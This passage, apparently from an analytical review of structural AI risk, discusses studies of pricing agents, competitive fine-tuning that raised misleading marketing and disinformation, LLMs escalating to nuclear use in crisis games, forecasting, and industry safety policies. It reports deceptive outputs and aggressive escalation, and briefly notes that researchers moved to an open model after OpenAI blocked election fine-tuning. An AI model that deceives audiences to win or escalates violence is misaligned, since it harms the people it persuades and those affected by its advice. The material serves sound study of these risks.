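Bichler and colleagues came closest to measuring that pressure, because they also compared the profits of sellers using different technologies. Language-model agents earned more than older programs that learned only from their own results, mainly because those programs explored for a long time and adapted slowly. A company whose competitors rely on such programs therefore has a reason to switch to language-model agents. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that also used their rivals' prices, so the pressure to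 switch would depend on which programs competitors already used.

Experimenters could extend this approach by letting people choose an agent, showing them what each choice earned, and tracking which agents spread. The result is hard to predict. When Fish and colleagues gave the two agents different instructions, the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more. Merchants who noticed this might copy those instructions, and prices might fall, or they might leave their agents alone because they expected a price war. The published market experiments don't show which is more likely because nobody in them could change agents or instructions during a run.

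### Training models to win an audience

Competition can also change a model before anyone uses it. If a company keeps the version of its model that sells best, it may end up with a more deceptive model without intending to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried to reproduce this process with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The models had three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two competing messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played an audience of 20 people with different personal backgrounds, who explained what they thought and picked the better message.

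El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task and used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation and other problems. They measured success by how far a trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

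The table shows the results for models that also learned from the comments.

| Model and task | Win rate above 50%, in percentage points | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
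| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou conclude that optimising models for competitive success "consistently erodes alignment". The table partly supports that claim, but "consistently" is too strong. Five of the six rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, whose posts there became both more popular and more accurate. The largest rise was Qwen's on social media, from about 17 to about 49 false posts out of 1,024, which the abstract reports as 188.6% more disinformation.

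The abstract's figures also need care because they combine results from different models. The paper's tables show that the 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from two differently trained versions of Llama. In the version with the larger sales gain, deception rose by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures pair a gain in votes from Llama with rises in disinformation and populist language from Qwen.

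A rise in misrepresentation after training also doesn't prove that competition caused it. Qwen's sales pitches barely became more successful, yet their rate of misrepresentation went up. The experiment compares trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change might come from the extra training itself. El and Zou could have checked this by training another copy of the model on messages chosen at random. If that copy had become just as deceptive, the audience's preferences would not have caused the change.

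El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand, 20 for each of the five problems, and mostly agreed with them. Twenty examples are too few to detect an error rate of one or two per cent, and several of the measured changes are no larger than that.

They also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, income and similar facts instead of personal backgrounds. The models again became better at winning. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% on average, and populist language in elections by 19.3%. Average disinformation in elections didn't change. On social media it rose by 9.2%, compared with 71.1% for the original audience, so the choice of audience strongly affected what the models learned.

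Human participants compared product descriptions from a trained and an untrained version of Llama, and preferred the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience had shown almost the same preference, which suggests that simulated customers can stand in for real ones when researchers measure persuasiveness, at least for this task. The result doesn't confirm that the trained model deceived people more, because participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. El and Zou acknowledge that real audiences can draw on outside knowledge and might punish false claims.

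### What training pressure leaves in a model

In the audience experiment, competition shapes each model during training. GPT-4o then scores each model's messages separately, which makes this a model-level test. The results suggest that pressure from outside a model can change its behaviour in ways that an ordinary test will detect, and even the strict view allows for this.

It is easier to detect a fault in a model than to trace its cause. Llama produced disinformation in 7.78% of its social-media posts before any competitive training, while Qwen's rate after competitive training was 4.79%. A tester who saw only those two scores would probably guess that Llama had been under more competitive pressure. To find the effect of competition, the tester needs a version of the same model from before the training, and usually only the developer has one.

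The experiment also leaves out managers' decisions. El and Zou chose to reward popularity and to keep training regardless of what the messages said. A real company might penalise false claims for fear of a lawsuit, or drop the penalty because a competitor was gaining customers. Those choices are part of the structural risk, and the experiment takes them as given. It can show what happens if a company optimises only for sales, but not how many companies would do so.

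A supplier can refuse to let campaigns train its models on election content. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, the company's system rejected the job because it blocks such training. They found no similar restriction for sales or social media. A supplier's rule applies to every campaign that uses its service, so no campaign loses ground to another customer by obeying it. But a campaign can still switch to an open model, as the researchers did.

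### Models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

The 2019 article's fullest example involved nuclear war, which language models have now fought in simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

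On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action. The two sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional attack to all-out nuclear war. A small proportion of actions accidentally became more aggressive than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible knew that this was an accident.

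At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further. The next table covers each model's 14 appearances, two of which come from the game it played against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached a strategic nuclear threat or beyond | Reached all-out nuclear war |
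|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it. The other two times, according to Payne's main account, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action and the accident rule turned it into all-out war, though in some footnotes he describes all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice.

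The models' behaviour changed with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of the games. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have called it restrained. Payne therefore argues that safety tests should vary the time pressure, but he admits that the games with deadlines also had different crisis stories, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

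Escalation also depended on the opponent. In a crisis about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear alerts and warnings. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same crisis, the game escalated to the use of nuclear weapons. Either model's behaviour on its own would not have been enough to predict the level of violence.

### How the rules of the game affect the result

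The 95% rate describes these models in this game. Twenty-one games are enough to reveal large patterns, as Payne says, but not to establish precise rates. No humans played under the same rules, so the games can't show whether people would have used fewer nuclear weapons. Payne calls the rates remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders knew that people would die.

The rules also reward escalation. After each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A side that got far enough ahead won outright. A concession would normally have lost territory, so a model that was trying to win had good reason to avoid one. This could explain why no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, a result Payne finds "somewhat alarming".

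In these games the rules are the structure, and they pushed players towards danger. Because the games used only one set of rules, it is hard to tell how much of the violence came from the rules and how much from the models' own tendencies. Payne could rerun the same crises under rules that gave no territory for escalation. If nuclear use fell sharply, the incentives would explain most of it, but if it stayed near 95%, the models' own tendencies would be a more likely cause.

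The games also don't test the 2019 argument about second-strike forces. In Payne's simulation, the ability of the nuclear forces to survive an attack is a fixed part of each country's description. No AI system searches for submarines, and no human leader has to decide whether to trust a report about one. Two of the three all-out wars occurred in the scenario about fear of a first strike, but that scenario differs from the others in several ways, so the fear may not have caused them.

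The findings bear more directly on another possible change, the use of AI to advise leaders. Payne notes that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, though he says nobody proposes letting a language model decide on nuclear war. If leaders relied on advice from models that treat tactical nuclear weapons as an ordinary tool, AI would have changed the conditions in which they decide. The games show what such a model might recommend under pressure, but they include no human leader who could reject the advice, or who might follow it because the other side's model worked faster.

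### Results that could settle the disagreement

A laboratory result would be evidence about structural risk if it predicted what happens outside the laboratory, and pricing offers the best chance of checking this. If researchers knew which agents the sellers in several hundred local markets were about to adopt, they could copy each market in the laboratory, with the same number of sellers, the same models and the same access to information, and publish a predicted price rise for each before the sellers started using the agents.

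Existing results suggest that prices should rise more where three sellers use similar agents than where five do, and less where one seller keeps an older program. If the markets with the highest predicted rises also had the highest actual rises, population experiments would have detected a structural effect. The researchers would also need to compare their predictions with simpler ones based only on the number of sellers or on each model's separate test scores, because economists might have been able to predict the same rises without the experiment.

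Nobody has yet been able to check these results for language models against real market data. Keppo and colleagues say that language-model agents are too new to have produced public data on a large scale. They cite a study of an earlier generation of pricing software, which found that profit margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This fits their finding that similar agents keep prices high more easily than mixed ones, but the software was different and the study came before their finding, so the match doesn't count as a successful prediction.

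If researchers repeatedly used laboratory markets to predict high prices where real prices stayed low, the experiments probably left something out, such as managers who overrule the agent, new companies entering the market or customers who shop elsewhere. These failures would support the strict view, at least until researchers could add the missing parts and predict prices correctly.

To run the equivalent check for deception, researchers would follow companies that adjust their models using customer feedback, record how strongly each company competes, and test successive versions of its model for false claims. If El and Zou are right, honesty should decline faster where competition is fiercer, and misrepresentation in sales should rise more reliably than disinformation, because it rose with both of their simulated audiences. Companies would have to share old versions of their models, which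 few have any reason to do.

No such check is possible for nuclear crises because, as Payne points out, no great-power crisis has ever led to the use of nuclear weapons, so there are no outcomes to predict. Researchers could still run crisis games with experienced officials and change one fact, telling half the groups that a rival's AI can probably locate their submarines. If those groups escalated earlier, the experiment would have measured the 2019 mechanism in people, though only in a game. Models could then play the same two versions. Researchers would have grounds to use models in place of officials only if the extra fact changed the models' decisions in roughly the same way as the officials'.

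## Whether effects on society can be forecast before release or traced afterwards

Laboratory markets and crisis games mostly leave out the people whose decisions create structural risk. A developer can account for these people by asking forecasters, before a release, how companies and governments will respond. Researchers can also measure what happened to workers and institutions after the release. On the strict view, neither method tests the model. People who think the evidence is missing because of neglect expect both methods to work reasonably well once someone funds them.

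### The acceleration forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI tried forecasting in March 2023, in a short section called "Acceleration" in the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied GPT-4. OpenAI feared that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring more advanced AI sooner, and it called these dangers "acceleration risk".

OpenAI recruited expert forecasters, judging their expertise by their numerical track records in forecasting competitions. The forecasters predicted how changes to the release's timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI would make money from the model would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card, credits Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker with the work on acceleration forecasting.

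The forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI either delayed GPT-4 by another six months or publicised the launch more quietly than it had GPT-3's. OpenAI did not publish probabilities, name the indicators or say how many forecasters took part, so readers can't tell whether the delay would have made a small or a large difference.

OpenAI released GPT-4 at the same time as the GPT-4 system card. It wrote that concern about acceleration was one reason it had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions. The most natural reading is that the forecasters considered a delay of six more months and OpenAI decided against it. But OpenAI did not date the forecasts, so the "further" six months may count from an earlier planned launch.

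OpenAI also doubted that quiet publicity would achieve much, because it had learned from recent launches that a low profile does little to slow competitors when the public can easily use a striking new ability. By then many people had used GPT-4 without knowing it, because it ran the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February. An employee of Manifold, a prediction market, recalled in *Chat GPT-4 is already here!!* that traders had put the chance of this at only 50–60%. Anyone forecasting the effects of a release therefore has to specify which event counts as the release.

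From a separate evaluation of international stability, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. It also listed conditions that could speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, export-control agreements, and unwritten know-how shared among scientists.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI described a different kind of structural risk. If several banks relied on GPT-4 to think about dangers in the economy, they might all make the same decisions and create a new danger. No bank would have misused the model, and each answer might look reasonable on its own.

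In the acceleration exercise, OpenAI's forecasters reversed the usual design of a safety test by taking the model as given and considering different ways of releasing it. A developer can evidently attempt a structural assessment before release, which weakens the claim that such an assessment is impossible. The exercise is consistent with the narrower claim that examining a model's own outputs is the wrong way to assess structural risk.

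OpenAI called its forecasting method experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates. Two years later, the outline of safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* listed harmful content, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), invented facts and bias, followed by outside red teaming. It did not list acceleration, and the risk lists in the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* do not include racing between companies. OpenAI may have continued the forecasts privately, but outsiders cannot check or learn from them if they are not published.

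### Predictions about choices that nobody made

Even with full numbers, the GPT-4 forecasts would have been hard to check. Suppose the forecasters had given a 70% chance that a rival would shorten its safety testing within a year if OpenAI launched in March, and a 50% chance if it waited until September. OpenAI then launched in March, so no one could observe what would have happened after a September launch.

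The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The March forecast would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the rival shortened its testing and 0.7² = 0.49 if it didn't.

Nobody could score the 50% forecast, because there was no September launch. Yet OpenAI needed to know the predicted benefit of waiting, which was the 20-point difference between the two forecasts.

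The difference between the two forecasts could also mislead OpenAI even if both were accurate. Companies tend to launch early when they already face strong rivals, and strong rivals are more likely to cut their testing whatever OpenAI does. Forecasters who knew this would predict more racing after an early launch even if the launch itself had no effect. To avoid this, they would have to predict what would happen if OpenAI chose the date by some unrelated method, such as a coin toss.

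A developer could randomize minor launch decisions, such as whether to hold a press event, and compare rivals' behaviour over many launches. It would be unlikely to randomize a decision as large as a six-month delay, so for the largest decisions people would have to judge forecasters by their record on similar questions.

### An index of pressures and simulated societies

Kyle Kilian, a researcher at the Transformative Futures Institute, doubts that forecasting alone can handle such questions, because past data are a poor guide to unprecedented change. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), he proposed combining an index with simulations and games. He agrees with Clarke that structural risk is clearer as a perspective than as a category, and he admits that measuring it "seems implausible or, at the very least, difficult and imprecise". He would therefore measure the forces behind it, of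 which he considers trust, power and incentives the most basic. He traces these forces from individuals and companies to states and the world.

His example of an index has four dimensions:

| Dimension | Variables | What analysts might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Acceleration and propagation | The pace of AI progress, and how widely AI systems spread |
| Integration | Commercial and defence | Adoption by companies, and reports of military use |
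| AI policy | Increase and decrease | Rules that come into force, and refusals to adopt good practice |
| Dependence | Individual and organisational | Reliance on AI for decisions, and demand for human workers |

Much of the data is already public, for example in Stanford University's AI Index. Analysts would convert each variable to a common scale, such as 1 to 100, and calculate a total for a country, an organisation or the world. Experts would have to turn press reports and other qualitative evidence into numbers. Kilian compares the result to the political-risk indices that governments and investors use to judge whether a country is stable.

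A combined score can hide important differences between countries. Suppose analysts average four scores, with higher numbers meaning more danger. A country that scores 80 on diffusion, 80 on integration, 20 on policy and 20 on dependence gets 50, as does a country that scores 50 on all four. The first is adopting AI quickly under strong rules, while the second is moderately exposed on every measure. Analysts who rely on the average assume that the two countries' risks are equal, but that depends on how far strong rules make up for fast adoption.

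Users can check a political-risk index against later coups and debt defaults. A structural-risk index would need similar outcomes to predict, such as shortened safety tests or broken agreements between rivals. Without them, a rising score would show only that AI was spreading, which people could already see from the index's input variables.

Kilian would also feed the index into agent-based models, which are computer simulations in which each person, company or state follows rules set by a programmer. A company might, for example, shorten its tests whenever a competitor gets ahead. The programmer could add a law, strengthen trust between states or slow the spread of technology, then run the simulation hundreds or thousands of times to see how often it ends in conflict.

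Such a model can show that certain rules produce a certain result, even an unexpected one, but not that real companies follow those rules, and several sets of rules may produce the same result. Kilian accepts that the models would only approximate reality and warns that too many agents and too much detail make them useless. He wants to use them to find general principles and suggest scenarios, which people would then explore in war games.

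### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

In one such game, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments, mainly those of the United States and China, and large technology companies. They compete to develop "radically transformative AI", which rivals or exceeds human intelligence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. Ross Gruetzemacher also belongs to Kilian's institute, so this work is not fully independent of Kilian's.

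In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team took it. Many players knew about AI safety. Teams playing companies spent much of the game warning others how serious the risk was, but cut corners near the end because they feared being overtaken. Teams rarely prioritized outside audits of the companies.

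Players in the games usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the leading side from deploying its AI. Facilitators came to think that states would need an agreement protecting one another's independence before either side had the technology. They also saw how easily deception could destroy such agreements.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked whether a danger would remain if somebody else stood in the decision-maker's place. Intelligence Rising comes close to an experiment on that question, because different people repeatedly faced a similar situation and made the same choice. If the 43 games were independent and every one offered the choice, a run without a single delay would suggest that fewer than about 7% of such teams would wait. (Statisticians get this upper limit by dividing three by the number of trials.)

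However, the figure applies only to players of this game, who were mostly young, well-educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. A real chief executive who deploys unsafe AI faces more serious consequences than a player does. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, so one side's gain tends to be another's loss. The game's designers wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks as well as to explore the future, and a game that usually ended safely would have raised less awareness.

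Some groups avoided disaster. Cooperation between states often helped, as did pausing development before anyone had built human-level AI. These pauses are consistent with the finding about delays, because they came before any team had a system ready to deploy. They suggest that restraint is easier at that earlier stage, though the facilitators thought such pauses might be less realistic.

The evidence about the games comes from an independent expert's structured interviews with three senior facilitators. The facilitators had also helped design the game and write the paper, and they were similar in age, gender and academic background. Their impression was that players acting for China took safety at least as seriously as those acting for the United States, but this may reflect how Western players imagine China more than China itself.

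Four years of real events allow a partial check on the game. Its designers made AI progress faster than their own median estimates because they wanted players to consider that possibility. Real progress was closer to the game's pace than to those estimates, but this doesn't show that the designers foresaw it. The game was less accurate about who would compete, which may matter more in a study of competition than accuracy about speed. It concentrated on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but smaller companies built many of the leading products. Players also had no way to represent the growing influence of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

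### Putting numbers on a scenario

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation routinely analyse accidents that have never happened. Similar analysis helped people decide what to do about smoking and the ozone layer. AI developers have been slower to adopt these methods, although they may waste effort on the wrong remedy if they act on early signs of a risk, and may act too late if they wait for clear evidence.

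*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes comprehensive AI risk modelling as at an early stage, with scenario-building and quantification often developing separately. Intelligence Rising, for example, produces detailed stories about how a race might end but no real-world probabilities. OpenAI's forecasters predicted indicators, but the company published no scenario linking them to a harm.

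Analysts could combine forecasting and tracing by dividing a scenario into steps. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that a rival regards a new model as a threat, a 30% chance that the rival then shortens its safety testing, and a 10% chance that the shorter testing causes it to miss a serious fault. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 2.7%. Forecasters could check the first two steps within months of a launch, long before anyone was harmed.

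The calculation would still cover only one route to harm. It would leave out others, such as a rival hiding the fault or a government responding to the launch, and any that nobody had thought of. A low total would therefore be weak evidence of safety. A high probability at one step would be more useful, because a developer or regulator could see where to intervene.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

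After a release, researchers can look for effects instead of predicting them. Employment is a promising place to start because companies keep detailed payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is exposed if AI can do many of its tasks.

An employment gap among young people in jobs exposed to AI could have causes other than AI, and Lambert and Schindler attribute it to remote work. The two explanations are hard to separate because tasks that suit a language model, such as handling text or code on a screen, can often be done from home too. Researchers could learn more from jobs where only one explanation applies, such as AI-exposed jobs that must be done on site. If the gap appeared in those jobs too, remote work would be a less convincing explanation.

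Even if AI caused the whole gap, nobody could attribute it to one model. Researchers usually rate exposure to AI by occupation, and these ratings don't show which model an employer uses. Many employers use several models and replace them often. Some may also hire fewer beginners because they expect next year's AI to do the work, in which case hiring would fall before that AI is released.

Better records would not fully solve the problem. Suppose two equally good models together reduce young workers' employment by 19%, and either one alone would reduce it by 18% because employers would switch to it. Withdrawing one model would then undo only one percentage point of the fall. By that measure, each model is responsible for one point, and the other 17 are attributed to neither. Dividing the total equally would assign 9.5 points to each model, but that would overstate how much employment a regulator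 could recover by banning one of them.

This pattern fits the 2025 definition of structural risk. Researchers may fail to trace the harm to a single model because their data are poor or because the harm is structural. To find out which, they could study what happens when one model is temporarily unavailable. If employers switched to a competitor's product and did not hire more young people, the single model's effect would be small even though AI's effect might be large.

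### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that many such changes could add up to a catastrophe in which people lose control of society without any sudden takeover by AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that they expect this loss to occur in the economy, culture and the state as AI becomes more capable than human experts. Companies would replace workers and let AI make economic decisions. AI would produce more of the culture that shapes people's beliefs, and an efficient, AI-run bureaucracy would no longer need democratic participation. Institutions would slowly stop serving human interests, and people would eventually be unable to reverse the process.

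This is perhaps the largest structural risk in the literature because every step could make sense to whoever takes it, and a model-level test would probably miss it.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the scenario is unlikely to happen as described. He objects that it treats technology as the main force in history and people as bystanders, and that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse, though real societies also resist. People who lose jobs or influence may form movements, demand laws or refuse to use AI, and countries may adopt it at different speeds. He expects serious social conflict rather than the quiet decline the scenario describes.

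Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they believe about AI. If customers wrongly think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. In the same way, fear of very advanced AI could disrupt a society before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity". Fear plays a similar part in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear scenario.

Jedlička's objection is persuasive against a scenario in which nobody resists, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Suppose society's dependence on AI grows by 10% a year and resistance reduces this to 6%. Dependence would then double in about 12 years instead of seven. The process would stop only if resistance grew stronger as dependence increased, but people who depend on AI for their income or information might find it harder to resist. He does not estimate the strength of either the resistance or the pressure toward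 dependence, and he uses historical comparisons mainly to suggest possible mechanisms.

Kulveit and colleagues' account implies that people will lose influence over institutions as AI does more of the work. If Jedlička is right, strikes, new laws and refusals to use AI should also increase, and should sometimes reverse the trend. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing industries or countries that adopt AI at different speeds. They would need to agree in advance on how to measure influence, because otherwise each side could interpret a failed protest as evidence for its own view.

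### What conversations reveal

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They searched for exchanges that could distort a person's view of reality, push them into value judgements that weren't their own, or lead them to act against their values. One example is a user who lets Claude write a whole message to a partner and appears to send it word for word.

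Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample, but were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. Even that rate could affect many people if a chatbot has millions of users. But the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment from the text and could not follow users afterwards to see whether their lives had changed.

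They also found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. A company that trains its models to earn good ratings may therefore reward behaviour that weakens users' judgement, and a company that refuses may lose customers. El and Zou's experiment with simulated audiences raised a similar concern. The ratings are evidence of a possible incentive, but they don't prove that companies respond to it.

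This study examines the replies of one company's chatbot, so its findings are easier to attribute to that chatbot than a labour study's are. But it reveals little about whether governments or employers still need people, which is the main concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A society could become much more dependent on AI even if every conversation were harmless.

Researchers can sometimes detect a social effect early without a company's private data. Discussion of emotional dependence on ChatGPT rose sharply on r/ChatGPT, a public forum for its users, nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. Forum users are not a representative sample, and people who feel no distress have less reason to post, so this kind of monitoring is better at detecting a new problem than at measuring its size.

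### Forecasts that can be proved wrong

Developers could test whether forecasters can predict structural effects by repeating the GPT-4 forecasting exercise with the missing details. Before each major release, forecasters would register probabilities for specific events, such as a named rival bringing forward its next launch or companies hiring fewer beginners in a given occupation. An independent organisation would hold the forecasts and later publish the scores.

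Past forecasts about AI provide mixed evidence on how well forecasting its effects on society might work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that both experts and professional forecasters in a 2022 tournament underestimated progress on AI tests. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, did better that year. He registered predictions for two tests of language models, and a year later the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predicted ranges, near the middle.

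A review published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that forecasts on the site Metaculus had only narrowly beaten chance. The reviewer also doubted whether some of the questions measured AI progress at all. One used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Another counted new research papers over about six months, a number that may depend more on conference deadlines than on progress. Forecasters of structural risk could easily make the same mistake, for example by counting rivals' product launches when they want to know how much testing rivals skip.

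These records mostly concern what AI can do and how fast research advances. To test predictions about society, an organiser could randomly assign forecasters to three groups. The first would see only the model's test scores, the second only the release plan and information about competitors, and the third both. If the third group did no better than the second over many releases, the model's scores added nothing, as the strict view implies. If the third group did clearly better, tests of a single model would contain useful information about structural risk. If no group beat a simple guess based on what followed earlier releases, people who think existing methods are good enough would have to explain that result.

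Publishing the forecasts early could change the outcomes they predict. A developer might delay a launch because of a worrying forecast, or a rival might hurry because it took the same forecast as a sign that the race was speeding up. The independent organisation could keep the forecasts sealed until after the events, but then nobody could use them to prevent harm. It could instead seal forecasts for routine releases to establish which forecasters are reliable, and publish the reliable forecasters' predictions immediately when a release looks dangerous.

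## Whether competing developers act on what tests show

A test of a model reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result. A developer that learns its model is dangerous can delay the release, add safeguards or go ahead anyway, and the consequences of each choice for the developer depend partly on what its rivals are doing. If competition often determines that choice, the same test will protect people less when developers are rushing to release models than when they aren't. Even misuse risk and accident risk would then depend on structure, because competition would affect how developers respond to test results.

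Rivalry could weaken a test in several ways. A company may shorten testing, or settle for weaker safeguards because a rival has none. Shevlane and colleagues warned that published results may alert rivals to a coming product and make them hurry. They also feared that developers would train models to pass the tests without making them safer, and compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Public evidence exists mainly for shorter testing and for safeguards that depend on rivals. When a company brings a launch forward, outsiders can rarely tell whether it was reacting to a competitor's test results or to ordinary business news.

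### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given testers only days to assess its models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that testing had also become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compared this with the six months allowed for GPT-4. The word "reckless" came from someone then testing OpenAI's models.

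The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI's six months on that model included safety research and revisions as well as testing. GPT-4 was also a much bigger step than many later releases, and a small update may need less testing. Still, the complaint came from people doing the work, who were well placed to judge whether they had enough time.

When a journalist asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the new version of the *Preparedness Framework*, published four days after the Financial Times article. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The company had therefore built automated evaluations to keep up with the "faster cadence" and continued to use experts for what it calls deep dives.

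Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model goes through automated tests. Each test has a score, chosen in advance, that would suggest the model has reached a dangerous level. If the model stays below those scores, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, may decide that no further action is necessary. The group can also ask for a deep dive, such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study of whether the model helps people with biological work, but a model can pass without one.

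Automation could make a few days of testing enough, but that doesn't mean they were enough in practice. Some evidence takes months to collect however many computers a company has. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended, so even a careful developer can end up with results for a model that the industry has already replaced.

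The story is fairly good evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing, but weaker evidence of why. News accounts linked the change to competition, while OpenAI stressed new technical methods. Both explanations could be true, since better methods let OpenAI release frequently and competition gave it a reason to.

Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum testing period, including time for outside researchers, so that no company could gain by testing for less time than its rivals. They also advised developers not to promise customers or investors a particular release date, and to have other projects ready to use the computers if a training run stopped, both of which would reduce what a company loses by waiting.

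### Safeguards that depend on a rival's conduct

Competition can also affect what OpenAI does after a test. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability (the two danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*) without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in that area. OpenAI must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

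Suppose 100 people want a model's help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's safeguards would stop 90 of them if no other model could help. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. All 90 can use the rival's model instead, so OpenAI's safeguards now prevent almost nothing, and relaxing them would seem to add little risk.

But the rival could make the same argument about OpenAI once OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards. Attackers would then have two unguarded models, and each company would be right that restoring only its own protections would stop few of them. Stopping them would require both companies to change. This is a structural harm under the 2025 definition, and it would result from two sensible calculations of marginal risk (the risk that one company adds to what others already impose).

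OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would partly work. Two companies that both kept this promise could not undercut each other, because each would have to be the stricter one. But if a third company made no such promise, both could lower their safeguards to just above its level.

Competitors' conduct matters even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence about other companies' safeguards, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore treat two identical models with the same scores differently in different years because the risk from other companies' deployments had changed.

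The clause permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so. OpenAI would have to announce the change, so outsiders could at least learn when it used the clause. OpenAI's planned rewrite of the framework may treat rivals differently.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026 by withdrawing an earlier promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set out capability levels and the protections each one required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

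Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

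An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations. In it, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

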